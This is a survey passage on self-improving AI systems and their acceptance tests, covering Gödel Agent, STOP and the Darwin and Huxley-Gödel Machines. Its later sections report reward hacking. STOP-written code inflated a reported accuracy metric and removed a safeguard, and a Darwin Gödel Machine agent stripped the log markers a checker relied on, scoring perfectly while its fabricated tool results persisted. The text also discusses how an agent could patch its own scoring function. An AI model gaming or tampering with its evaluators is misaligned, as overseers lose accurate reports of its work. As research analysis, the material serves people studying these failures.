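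Simply granting the agent this trust causes a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe the procrastination paradox. An agent has to make sure somebody eventually presses a button. It can press the button now or leave the job to a successor it trusts to get it done. The successor can reason the same way, so each agent can justify waiting and nobody ever presses the button.

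Several partial solutions exist. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), earlier work produced two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive strength falls below a set level. The paper also discusses the possibility of restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. This restriction would remove some of what distinguishes the Gödel machine from systems with a fixed outer loop.

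Other proposals change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, widely used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. Another approach is to require less than certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013, as a partial way around the obstacle. The paper's own construction requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

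These results do not yet solve the problem for a machine like Schmidhuber's. *Embedded Agency* reported in 2019 that they covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as that of agents that aim for an acceptable threshold. A Gödel machine compares expected utilities, so it must determine which option is better, not just whether an option is good enough.

### What people have built

Nobody appears to have built a Gödel machine that proves the value of a substantial rewrite and then makes it. Schmidhuber left open which theorems people should supply as axioms so that the searcher would not have to prove everything from scratch. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, mention Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's 2012 extension to self-reflective interpreters, and say that a feasible implementation remained elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived. But the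 agents they list rewrite their own code without requiring a proof, so they lack the guarantee that a proof would give. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites on benchmarks, and Gödel Agent leaves the decision to a language model.

The main obstacle is practical. Proving that a new prompt will make a language model solve more tasks would require a formal theory of how the model responds to prompts, and no such theory exists. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same point about complex learning systems in general, saying that the difficulty is obtaining the required model and proof, not uncertainty itself.

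### Statistical tests in place of proofs

Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical certificate. Their system runs the current version and the candidate on the same randomly drawn tasks and accepts the candidate only if the evidence for an improvement is strong enough. The chance that the system ever accepts a change that brings no improvement is at most δ, a limit set by the user.

This limit has to cover all the system's tests together. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless change, and the system tests 40 useless changes independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. Wu and colleagues therefore give each test its own share of the limit δ, for example δ / (k × (k + 1)) for the k-th test. If δ is 0.05, the shares are 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on, and they never add up to more than 0.05.

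Each test works like a bet that the candidate is better than the current version. The system starts with a stake of 1 and, with a betting fraction of one half, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate solves a task and by 0.5 whenever only the current version does. If the candidate is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 0.025. The system can therefore check the stake after every task and accept the candidate as soon as it reaches 40. Without a loss, that takes ten wins in the first test, since 1.5^9 is only about 38 and 1.5^10 is about 58. In the tenth test, where the threshold is 2,200, it takes 19.

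Small improvements require a lot of evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many tasks are enough in a simpler test with a fixed number of tasks. At the first test's level of 0.025, a candidate that is truly ten percentage points better has a 90% chance of acceptance after about 2,400 paired tasks. A candidate that is only two points better needs about 59,000 for the same chance. Other tests may need fewer, but a system whose benchmark has a few hundred tasks will still reject many real improvements.

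Without such a test, mistakes are common. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a program for numerical integration repeatedly changed how finely it divided an interval. One gate accepted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks. In 76.5% of runs with an error tolerance of 0.001, that gate accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. Their demonstration on a real learning system is much smaller: an image-classification run with two tests, in which the gate accepted one new version of the model and rejected the next. They don't claim that this result shows anything about error rates in long runs.

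Moser and colleagues show that automatic gates are still limited even when some error is allowed. In the general case, no randomised gate can accept every improvement with a probability of at least two thirds and everything else with a probability of at most one third. The statistical version avoids this result because it limits only false acceptances and doesn't guarantee that any improvement will be accepted. It also measures a program's average score over a defined set of tasks, not everything the program might do if it ran for ever.

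The statistical version also gives up the original machine's ability to rewrite its own acceptance rule, which the Gödel machine could in principle do under the same theorem as any other change. In Wu and colleagues' design, the candidate cannot rewrite the evaluator, the test that issues certificates, the record of the error budget or the rules for access to the test data. A change to any of these needs a separate justification, and a certificate issued under the old rule doesn't authorise it.

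Later work deals with ways the statistics can fail. *PACE* (2026) also treats acceptance as a test that the system can check after every task. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) point out that PACE limits the error only within a single round. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on the work of Wu and colleagues and adds a correction for edits that change the conditions under which the system judges them. Wu and colleagues say the safety of that combination is still unproved.

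Reusing test tasks is another problem, because each decision to accept or reject a proposal reveals something about the tasks that later proposals can exploit. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents a method that shows the proposer only these decisions and divides the error budget over all possible sequences of them, of which there are 1,024 after ten decisions.

Gao and colleagues set a more lenient target: limiting the expected share of accepted updates that do unacceptable harm. With a 5% limit, one harmful update among 20 accepted would be unsurprising. This makes it easier for good updates to pass, but it is poorly suited to settings where a single bad update could be disastrous. They tested the method on question-answering and programming benchmarks with two language models. On average, 45.59% of the updates accepted by a simple "higher score wins" gate were inferior,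 compared with 2.78% under their method. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing validation tasks inflates the scores.

The method also gives a language model limited influence over the acceptance rule. Before each test, the model reads the proposed update and the history so far, and its assessment adjusts how much of the remaining error budget the test may use. Suppose the remaining budget is 0.05 and the system has accepted four updates. If the test may use a fifth of that budget, its error level is 0.2 × 0.05 × (4 + 1) = 0.05, and the stake must reach 20. If the model's assessment doubles that fraction, the stake need only reach 10, but the test uses 0.02 of the budget instead of 0.01. A misguided assessment can waste the budget on bad candidates and make it harder for later good ones to pass, but it cannot raise the total budget or change how the system scores the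 tasks.

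## Gödel Agent: a language model that judges its own rewrites

Gödel Agent (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a program that uses a large language model to rewrite its own code while running. It borrows this idea from the Gödel machine but drops the requirement to prove that a rewrite will help, and doesn't replace the proof with a statistical test. The language model reads the latest benchmark score and chooses whether to keep a change, undo it or try something else.

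### How the agent rewrites itself

The agent has two parts. The policy, π, solves the tasks, and the learning algorithm, I, changes the agent. In most earlier systems people wrote I and it stayed the same, but here both parts can change at every step t:

π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)[π(t), I(t), r(t), g], where r(t) = U(E, π(t))

E is the environment, for example a set of maths problems with known answers. U is the utility function that scores the policy on those problems, r is the score, and g is a goal written in words. The learning algorithm appears on both sides because it takes its own code as input and returns a new version.

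The program begins by collecting its own source code and scoring the starting policy. It then calls SELF_IMPROVE, in which a decision function, f₀, gives the language model the code, the latest score and the goal. The model returns a list of actions, and a second function carries them out in order. The model can read the agent's current code, run the policy on validation tasks to get a new score, replace code with new code it has written, or call SELF_IMPROVE again.

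Gödel Agent replaces its code by monkey patching, which means swapping a function inside a running Python program. Suppose the function that solves tasks gets one answer to each question from GPT-3.5. After a patch, the same name refers to a function that gets five answers and returns the most common one, so the next question goes to the new function. Yin and colleagues made SELF_IMPROVE call itself because a loop that has already started would keep running its old code. Each new call runs the current version of SELF_IMPROVE, including any changes the agent has made to it.

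They also let the model reason before acting, run Python or Bash code, and call other language models. If an action causes an error, the agent skips the remaining actions on its list and passes the error message to the next step.

### Who decides whether to continue

The process continues only if the model's list includes the action that calls SELF_IMPROVE again. Otherwise the function returns the current policy. f₀ therefore determines whether the process continues, and f₀ is part of the code that the agent can replace. For example, a patch could stop the process as soon as the score reaches 60%. Another could remove the score from the information that f₀ gives the model, which would then have to choose changes without it. The algorithm would accept either patch just as it would accept a better prompt.

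The published algorithm has no separate acceptance rule. A patch takes effect at once, before its score is known, and the agent returns to the old code only if the model chooses to restore it. The goal prompt includes advice to explore other methods if performance doesn't improve and to restore the original state if a bug persists, but no code enforces this advice.

Ren and colleagues see a related weakness in Eurisko's reliance on its user, and they consider reliable internal evaluation an unsolved problem for modern agents too.

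### What was editable in practice

In Yin and colleagues' formula, the agent's policy and learning algorithm change from step to step, but its utility function and goal stay the same. This is narrower than their description of the agent as fully self-referential and able to improve itself without any limitation. A Gödel machine could in principle rewrite its utility function too. Yin and colleagues also kept the language model's weights fixed and left fine-tuning them to future work.

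The benchmarks supplied the questions and correct answers, so in that sense the score came from outside the agent. It is unclear whether the agent could have changed how the program calculated the score. The goal prompt gives the model full access to global variables, functions and modules, and places all functions in a module called agent_module. One function listed in the prompt, action_evaluate_on_task, measures the solver's performance. If the agent could patch this function like any other, it could have made the function always return 100%. The prompt forbids changes to a function's interface, but this patch would not require any.

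Yin and colleagues don't describe anything that prevented the agent from changing the scoring code, though they recommend isolated environments and limits on modification as precautions for agents of this kind. Readers can check the released code to see whether scoring ran in a separate process. The researchers report no tampering, but they don't describe looking for it. A false validation score would have misled the agent without raising its result on the held-out test, provided the researchers ran that test with unmodified scoring code.

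In some runs, the agent edited its own improvement procedure by adding more detailed error reports, making the optimisation run in parallel, improving its logs and removing redundant code. These changes affect how it finds and tests ideas. Yin and colleagues report no run in which the agent changed the conditions for keeping a rewrite, although such a change would be hard to spot when the conditions exist mainly in a language model's response to a prompt.

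### Scores on four benchmarks

The main experiments used four benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MGSM (school maths problems in several languages), MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the changes, and the older, weaker GPT-3.5 answered the questions. Each benchmark had six independent runs of up to 30 iterations, all starting from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step.

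The strongest competitor was Meta Agent Search, a 2024 method by Hu, Lu and Clune in which a fixed procedure designs new agents. The DROP scores below are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.2 | 65.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
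| MGSM | 28.0 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| MMLU | 65.4 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| GPQA | 29.2 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Gödel Agent clearly beat Meta Agent Search only on MGSM. On the other three benchmarks, their 95% confidence intervals overlap. But a full run of 30 iterations across the four benchmarks cost about $15 with Gödel Agent, compared with $300 with Meta Agent Search. Most of the $15 came from the growing history the agent kept.

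The large gain on MGSM is hard to interpret. The best policy the agent found there asks GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step answers, tells it to verify each step and give an integer, and returns the most common answer. Self-consistency, one of the hand-designed methods, also takes the most common of several step-by-step answers but scored only 28.2, 36 points lower. Yin and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from Hu, Lu and Clune, so part of the difference may come from the wording of the prompts or the way the program read the answers. An analysis that the agent wrote during one run also suggests this. It describes a solver that made a single model call, required an integer and already scored 45% on the validation set.

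The goal prompt also lists several known techniques the agent could try, including debate between models and assigning them different roles. The agent's best policies for DROP and GPQA both use role prompts.

The validation scores that guided the model were noisy. GPQA had only 32 validation questions, so each was worth about 3 points, and the gain over chain of thought in the table equals fewer than two questions. The other benchmarks had 128 each. With 128 questions, if a rewrite lowers true accuracy from 60% to 57% and the chance errors in the two scores are independent, the rewrite will still look like an improvement about 30% of the time.

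In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues removed the restriction to GPT-3.5. The scores rose to 90.5 on DROP, 90.6 on MGSM, 87.9 on MMLU and 55.7 on GPQA, mainly because the agent asked more powerful models such as GPT-4o for help. This wasn't tampering, but it is weak evidence of self-improvement because the agent mostly relied on better models that others had trained.

Free editing produced a more impressive result in the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After failing six times to improve a solver based on a language model, the agent replaced it with an ordinary search program that tries the possible combinations, which solved every puzzle. A system that could edit only its prompts could not have made that change.

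### Drops, crashes and runs that ended worse

Yin and colleagues also ran 100 optimisation trials on MGSM. The score fell temporarily in 92% of them, 4% terminated unexpectedly, and 14% ended with a version that performed worse than the starting policy.

The crashes typically happened when the agent modified its own improvement code and could no longer continue. They are the clearest evidence that it could change the core of its own improvement loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine limits this kind of damage by keeping an archive of earlier versions.

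The outer program could have prevented many of the failed runs by saving the best-scoring version so far, including the starting one, and returning it at the end. The returned version would then never have had a lower validation score than the starting one. The agent could still have explored changes that temporarily lowered the score, as most of the successful runs evidently did.

One published run on MGSM shows how bad an intermediate version can be. At the sixth iteration, the solver uses keyword rules instead of a language model. It picks out the numbers in the question and adds them if the text contains "sum" or "total", subtracts or multiplies them for a few other English words, and otherwise answers 0. Given "Ann buys 3 bags of 4 apples. How many apples in total?", it would answer 7. By the fourteenth iteration, the agent has gone back to using GPT-3.5.

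Recovery depended heavily on features that people had added. The MGSM score was 64.2 with all of them, but only 49.4 without the error handling and 50.8 without the step for thinking before acting. Removing the tool for running code lowered it by only 7.1 points, and removing the tool for calling models by 3.8, because the agent could write replacements for them.

### What later comparisons add

These results come from models that were current in 2024, and later papers have not independently confirmed them. *Learn Like Humans* (2026) compares its own method with Gödel Agent on the same four benchmarks, again with GPT-3.5, but copies Gödel Agent's scores from Yin and colleagues. Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) repeats the scores in a survey of related systems.

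Stronger models may leave less to gain from such rewrites. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) tested a different self-editing system on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The reasoning model o3-mini alone averaged 83% (87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond), while the full agent averaged 76% and improved little over its iterations. In many runs, the main agent passed the problem to a sub-agent that used o3-mini.

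Zhou's own experiments come closer to testing whether it helps to let a system rewrite its improvement procedure. One layer of the system rewrites the harness. A second layer rewrites the first layer's strategy, including how it picks an earlier version to build on and which new versions it keeps. Both layers use the same unchanged model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the tasks are text-based games. Switching off the second layer reduced progress from 65.0% to 46.0% on TextWorld, from 44.6% to 36.4% on Crafter, from 81.3% to 77.3% on BabyAI and from 15.8% to 5.8% on MiniHack.

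In those games, the system practised on the same tasks Zhou used for the final test, though with new random starting conditions. On held-out puzzles from another game, BabaIsAI, the second layer made almost no difference. Average progress on the three groups of puzzles was 0.98, 1.00 and 0.36 with the second layer, and 1.00, 0.96 and 0.34 without it. The first two groups were too easy for the evolved systems to show much difference, so the evidence for a general benefit is still limited.

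Zhou kept the evaluation, the division of the data and the code that runs the second layer outside the system's control. *POLARIS*, a Gödel agent for small language models, restricts its changes to small patches that people can audit and applies conservative checks. Both designs give up some of the freedom that Yin and colleagues wanted. On a web page about *Gödel Agent*, Yin accepts that we are still far from systems that can fundamentally redesign their own architectures.

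### STOP: a self-rewriting improver with a fixed utility

A year before Gödel Agent, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) also let a program rewrite the code that makes improvements, in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, but they fixed the utility used to score each version. The program, called an improver, takes a task's utility function, a starting solution and a language model, and returns a new solution. The first improver prompts the model for several candidates and returns the one with the highest utility.

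STOP measures an improver I by the average quality of the solutions it produces over a set of tasks, D:

û(I) = average over (u, s) in D of u(I(u, s, L))

It then gives the improver its own code as the solution to improve, with û as the utility:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

Suppose the current improver produces solutions that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on three tasks, so its û is 0.6. The model suggests a new improver whose solutions score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, for a û of 0.7. The current improver returns the new one, which runs the next round.

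The search and selection rules are inside the improver, so STOP can rewrite them. After ten rounds, one improver kept its three best solutions, varied how randomly the language model answered, and stopped after repeated failures. Another proposed design used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. The system was rewriting its own acceptance rule, but people could still compare the old and new versions because û did not change.

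Zelikman and colleagues first tested STOP on a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles across five runs rose over one to three rounds, although individual runs did not improve at every step. The researchers then applied one of the better improvers, after four rounds, to five other tasks without changing it further.

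| Task | First improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|
| String puzzle | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network (maxcut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Bit puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improver was developed without these tasks, so it had learned something more general than how to solve the bit puzzle. But the table shows one of the better improvers, and an average one might transfer less well. Zelikman and colleagues did not believe STOP's programs were better than those written by experts.

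With GPT-3.5, the average score fell over the rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. The average score fell more gradually with Mixtral, an open model. STOP adopts whatever the current improver returns, so a bad improver can produce an even worse successor. Some of the methods GPT-3.5 generated also damaged long programs more than short ones. One replaced text at random, with a small chance of changing each line. With a 2% chance per line, a 20-line solution stays unchanged 67% of the time, but a 100-line improver only 13% of the time.

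The fixed utility could still contain errors. In an early version of the bit puzzle, it counted matches between predictions and labels and divided by the number of labels. Some rewritten code gamed this measure by returning its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which produced a reported accuracy of more than 1,000%. The software probably compared every prediction with every label. With 30 of each, that makes 900 comparisons, and if half of them match, the "accuracy" is 450/30, or 1,500%. Some of the generated programs also dropped a safeguard that Zelikman and colleagues had built into the code.

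## The Darwin Gödel Machine: self-rewriting agents under a fixed selection procedure

STOP let a program rewrite its own search and selection rules under a fixed utility. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 keeps those rules fixed as well. Zhang and colleagues used coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to fix bugs and write software. The agents can rewrite their own code, but they cannot change how the outer loop stores versions, chooses parents or scores the results. Because changing its own code is also a software task, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at a coding benchmark will also get better at improving itself.

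### How one agent produces the next

The first agent is deliberately simple. It gives a language model two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views files or overwrites them completely. After the outer loop picks a parent, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, then suggests one improvement. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

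Each child first attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the outer loop discards it. Otherwise it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents then attempt another 140. In the main run, about half of the 80 children passed the first check.

Zhang and colleagues name the fixed archive and parent selection as a limit of their system. They attribute this to their computing budget, since evolving these parts too could take exponentially more computation. The outer loop is code, so a coding agent could in principle edit it, and a side experiment in *Hyperagents* later opened parent selection to editing. *Hyperagents* identifies another bottleneck in the step where o1 decides what to improve, which uses a handcrafted procedure that the agents cannot modify either. It also argues that the design depends on the benchmark being about code, because an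 agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at rewriting itself.

### The parent selection formula

The original formula has the same form as the one in *Hyperagents*, but with a fixed midpoint of 0.5:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The first factor is a sigmoid that rises with the score. An agent's chance of selection is again its share of the total weight. The loop never selects an agent with a perfect score.

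*Hyperagents* replaced 0.5 with the average of the three best scores. If an archive holds three agents that score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, the moving midpoint is 0.45, and the two versions of the rule give similar results:

| Agent | Weight (midpoint 0.45) | Chance | Weight (midpoint 0.5) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.50, four children | 0.12 | 17% | 0.10 | 18% |
| Score 0.45, one child | 0.25 | 33% | 0.19 | 34% |
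| Score 0.40, no children | 0.38 | 50% | 0.27 | 48% |

The midpoint matters more when scores are far from 0.5. With the fixed midpoint, a childless agent that scores 0.2 is 2.6 times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.1. For scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the ratio is only 1.03. A midpoint halfway between the two scores gives a ratio of 1.65 in both cases. The fixed value suited the 2025 runs, whose best agents scored about 50% or less, but it would barely distinguish between agents in an archive where most score over 80%.

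The second factor counts only working children, so an agent whose children all break keeps its full bonus. The loop can then keep selecting that agent without producing a usable child.

### What the agents gained in 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from Python projects on GitHub, and Polyglot of smaller programming tasks in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks.

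The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench and from 14.0% to 38.0% on the Polyglot tasks used in the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. A somewhat smaller gain is normal, because the agent with the best score on 50 tasks has usually been a little lucky on them.

Many of the changes were ones a human programmer might have made. The agents learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. The final SWE-bench agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but was still behind the best closed systems. The run took about two weeks.

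The SWE-bench score isn't a held-out result, since the search used the same benchmark. The prompt for o1 included the hidden tests for the failed task, but also an instruction to propose improvements that were not specific to any one problem. Transfer to other benchmarks is better evidence. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

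Transfer to other language models was also uneven. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the starting agent by only 1.2 points on Polyglot when both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as evidence of general improvement, but the second gain seems too small to support that.

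### Removing self-improvement or the archive

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

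In the second row, the agents still change, but they never use their improvements when writing the next change. This version made nearly two thirds of the full gain on SWE-bench, so most of the progress did not require agents to become better at modifying agents. The remaining 11 points are the paper's evidence that self-improvement helps.

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because a bad change became the starting point for the next change and there was no earlier version to return to. The archive also let the full system recover from temporary drops in performance. The ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent include two that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. If the system had always picked the top scorer, it would probably have abandoned both.

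The third row is the most relevant to the value of a selection rule, because that version differs from the full system only in how it picks parents. It scored about 10 points lower on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The Polyglot gap is large compared with that variation, but how much the reduced versions vary between runs is unknown.

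### A perfect score with the fault still there

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the agents. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a long history of tool use in its context, it sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of calling the tool. In one example, its output showed six tests passing, although it had not run any.

The agent's code added special markers to the log at every real tool call. A model that made up a tool call tended to copy these markers too, so the researchers' detector searched for them in the model's own text. An agent could earn up to one point for having no copied markers and up to one more for actually using tools in every call to the model. The score was averaged over three SWE-bench tasks.

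Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logs and tried measures such as deleting tool results when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two changes. Its code no longer wrote the markers that the checking function looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. The function therefore found no markers, but the underlying fault remained.

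The edit looks like routine tidying. It replaces the markers with a structured record of each tool call, and a comment in the code describes it that way. The code does not show whether the model "meant" to defeat the check, and the score is the same either way.

Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. It is a borderline case between gaming and tampering, because the edit left the checking function unchanged but altered what the agent's code wrote to the log that the function depended on. If the log counts as part of the evaluator, this was tampering. Lenat had met the same problem with H59, which raised its rating by writing to a list of discoverers. Keeping the outer loop fixed protects the code that compares scores, but not the records the scores depend on. A log written by the sandbox, outside the agent's reach, would have blocked this particular edit.

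The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents. They found this kind of hacking more often when the functions were visible, but they give no rates. The case shows that hiding the evaluator is not enough to prevent such edits. It does not show how common they are, which later audits have tried to measure. Because the fixed archive kept every version's code and ancestry, the researchers could trace the perfect score to a specific edit.

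### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that they will have good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. They weighted each agent by the number of tests it had taken and found a correlation of only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, so an agent that scores well can still be a poor starting point for further changes.

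Wang and colleagues, who first posted the paper in October 2025, therefore wrote a new selection rule based on families of agents. A clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley, is an agent together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the quality of the best agent that its clade can be expected to contain at the end of the search:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′) over every a′ in the final clade of a]

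U is an agent's true success rate on the tasks, and E is the average over the ways the search might continue. This depends on the future, so the system uses an estimate based on the results so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A has passed 12 of 20 tests, and its two children have passed 4 of 10 and 3 of 10. Agent B has passed only 8 of 20, but its two children have passed 14 of 20 and 6 of 10. A's clade has passed 19 of 40 tests (47.5%) and B's clade has passed 28 of 50 (56%), so the new rule favours B. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B, since A itself has the higher score and both agents have two children.

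The rule also uses Thompson sampling to allow for uncertainty. For each agent, it draws a random number from a probability distribution centred near the success rate of that agent's clade, and it selects the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide if the clade has taken few tests. Between A and B alone, the rule would select B about 79% of the time at the start of the search. It narrows the distributions as the budget runs down, so with a tenth of the budget left, it would select B about 99% of the time.

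The pooled rate is an average, but the definition is based on the best member of the clade. A clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones could therefore get a low estimate. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by running more tests on agents that are doing well, which gives those agents more weight in the pooled rate.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing agents from creating them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each working child on dozens of tasks straight away, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time and can stop testing a child that fails repeatedly. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents, averaging roughly 15 tests each.

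### The link to the original Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to every agent's exact CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. In their version, the Gödel machine chooses between one parent and one child to be the next parent, and only the final agent's performance counts. Repeating a test doesn't change its expected result, each self-modification uses one unit of budget, and proofs use none. Under these conditions, an agent's CMP equals the expected final result of choosing it, so choosing the agent with the higher CMP is optimal.

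The theorem gives a reason to target CMP, but it doesn't show how well the Huxley-Gödel Machine performs. Knowing the exact CMP amounts to knowing in advance which choice will turn out best, and the real system has only the pooled estimate. The theorem also assumes that proofs use no resources, which removes the main practical obstacle to Schmidhuber's design.

### How much the new rule helped

The clade estimate predicted the best descendant better than the agent's own score did. Its weighted correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own tests and the branch containing the best descendant. Without weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.41 for the agent's own score. Each correlation also seems to come from the tree that its own method grew, so the comparison does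 not test both predictors on the same agents.

In the comparison of final agents, every method started from the same agent, used the same models and had a limit of 800 tests. SICA, the system from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, always builds on the highest-scoring agent so far.

| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
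| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

Wang and colleagues' system leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks on SWE-bench, 34 to 32. The Polyglot percentages fit a set of 59 tasks, which would make that gap two tasks as well. Differences this small could easily be luck, particularly as the search used the same tasks. The saving in computing time is much larger, but some of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel, which is unrelated to how the system chooses parents. Because Wang and colleagues changed the selection rule, the testing schedule and the parallel running together, the table doesn't show how much the clade estimate contributed.

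A larger run with GPT-5 mini used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 tests. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The starting agent had only a shell tool, but with a newer model and a longer time limit it already beat the 50.0% that the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2025 scores are therefore out of date as a measure of what coding agents can do, though the comparisons between versions of the system are still informative.

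Wang and colleagues then tested the evolved agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, excluding the tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 207 remaining tasks, the starting agent solved 34.8% and the evolved agent solved 40.1%, a difference of 11 tasks. The human-designed SWE-agent solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the evolved agent. This supports the paper's claim of human-level agent design on this benchmark, but doesn't show that the evolved agent is better.

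### DarwinX: a limit on what a change may break

In *DarwinX*, Dai, Tan and colleagues (2026) wanted to prevent changes that help with one kind of task but harm another, because a high average can hide the loss of an ability. Their system evolves the harness of Salesforce's agent Monet and leaves the language model unchanged. As in the two systems above, people wrote the selection rules.

The acceptance rule compares a child with its parent task by task. If p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed on a task, then:

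net gain g = sum over all tasks of (child's p − parent's p)

regression R = sum of the losses on the tasks where the child does worse

The child passes if g is greater than 0 and R is no more than a set limit. The table compares two possible children of the same parent:

| Task | Parent | Child 1 | Child 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
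| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Net gain | | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Regression | | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Child 2 has the higher average but has lost the ability to do task 1. With a limit of 0.3, DarwinX would accept only child 1. The Darwin Gödel Machine would keep both and be more likely to build on child 2.

Selection depends on both the numbers and a language-model verifier, which reads the evidence from the trials and decides whether to promote the child or revert the change. The system re-tests a promoted child on tasks its ancestors could solve before using it as a parent. Dai and colleagues describe their selection as depending purely on measured fitness, which understates the verifier's role.

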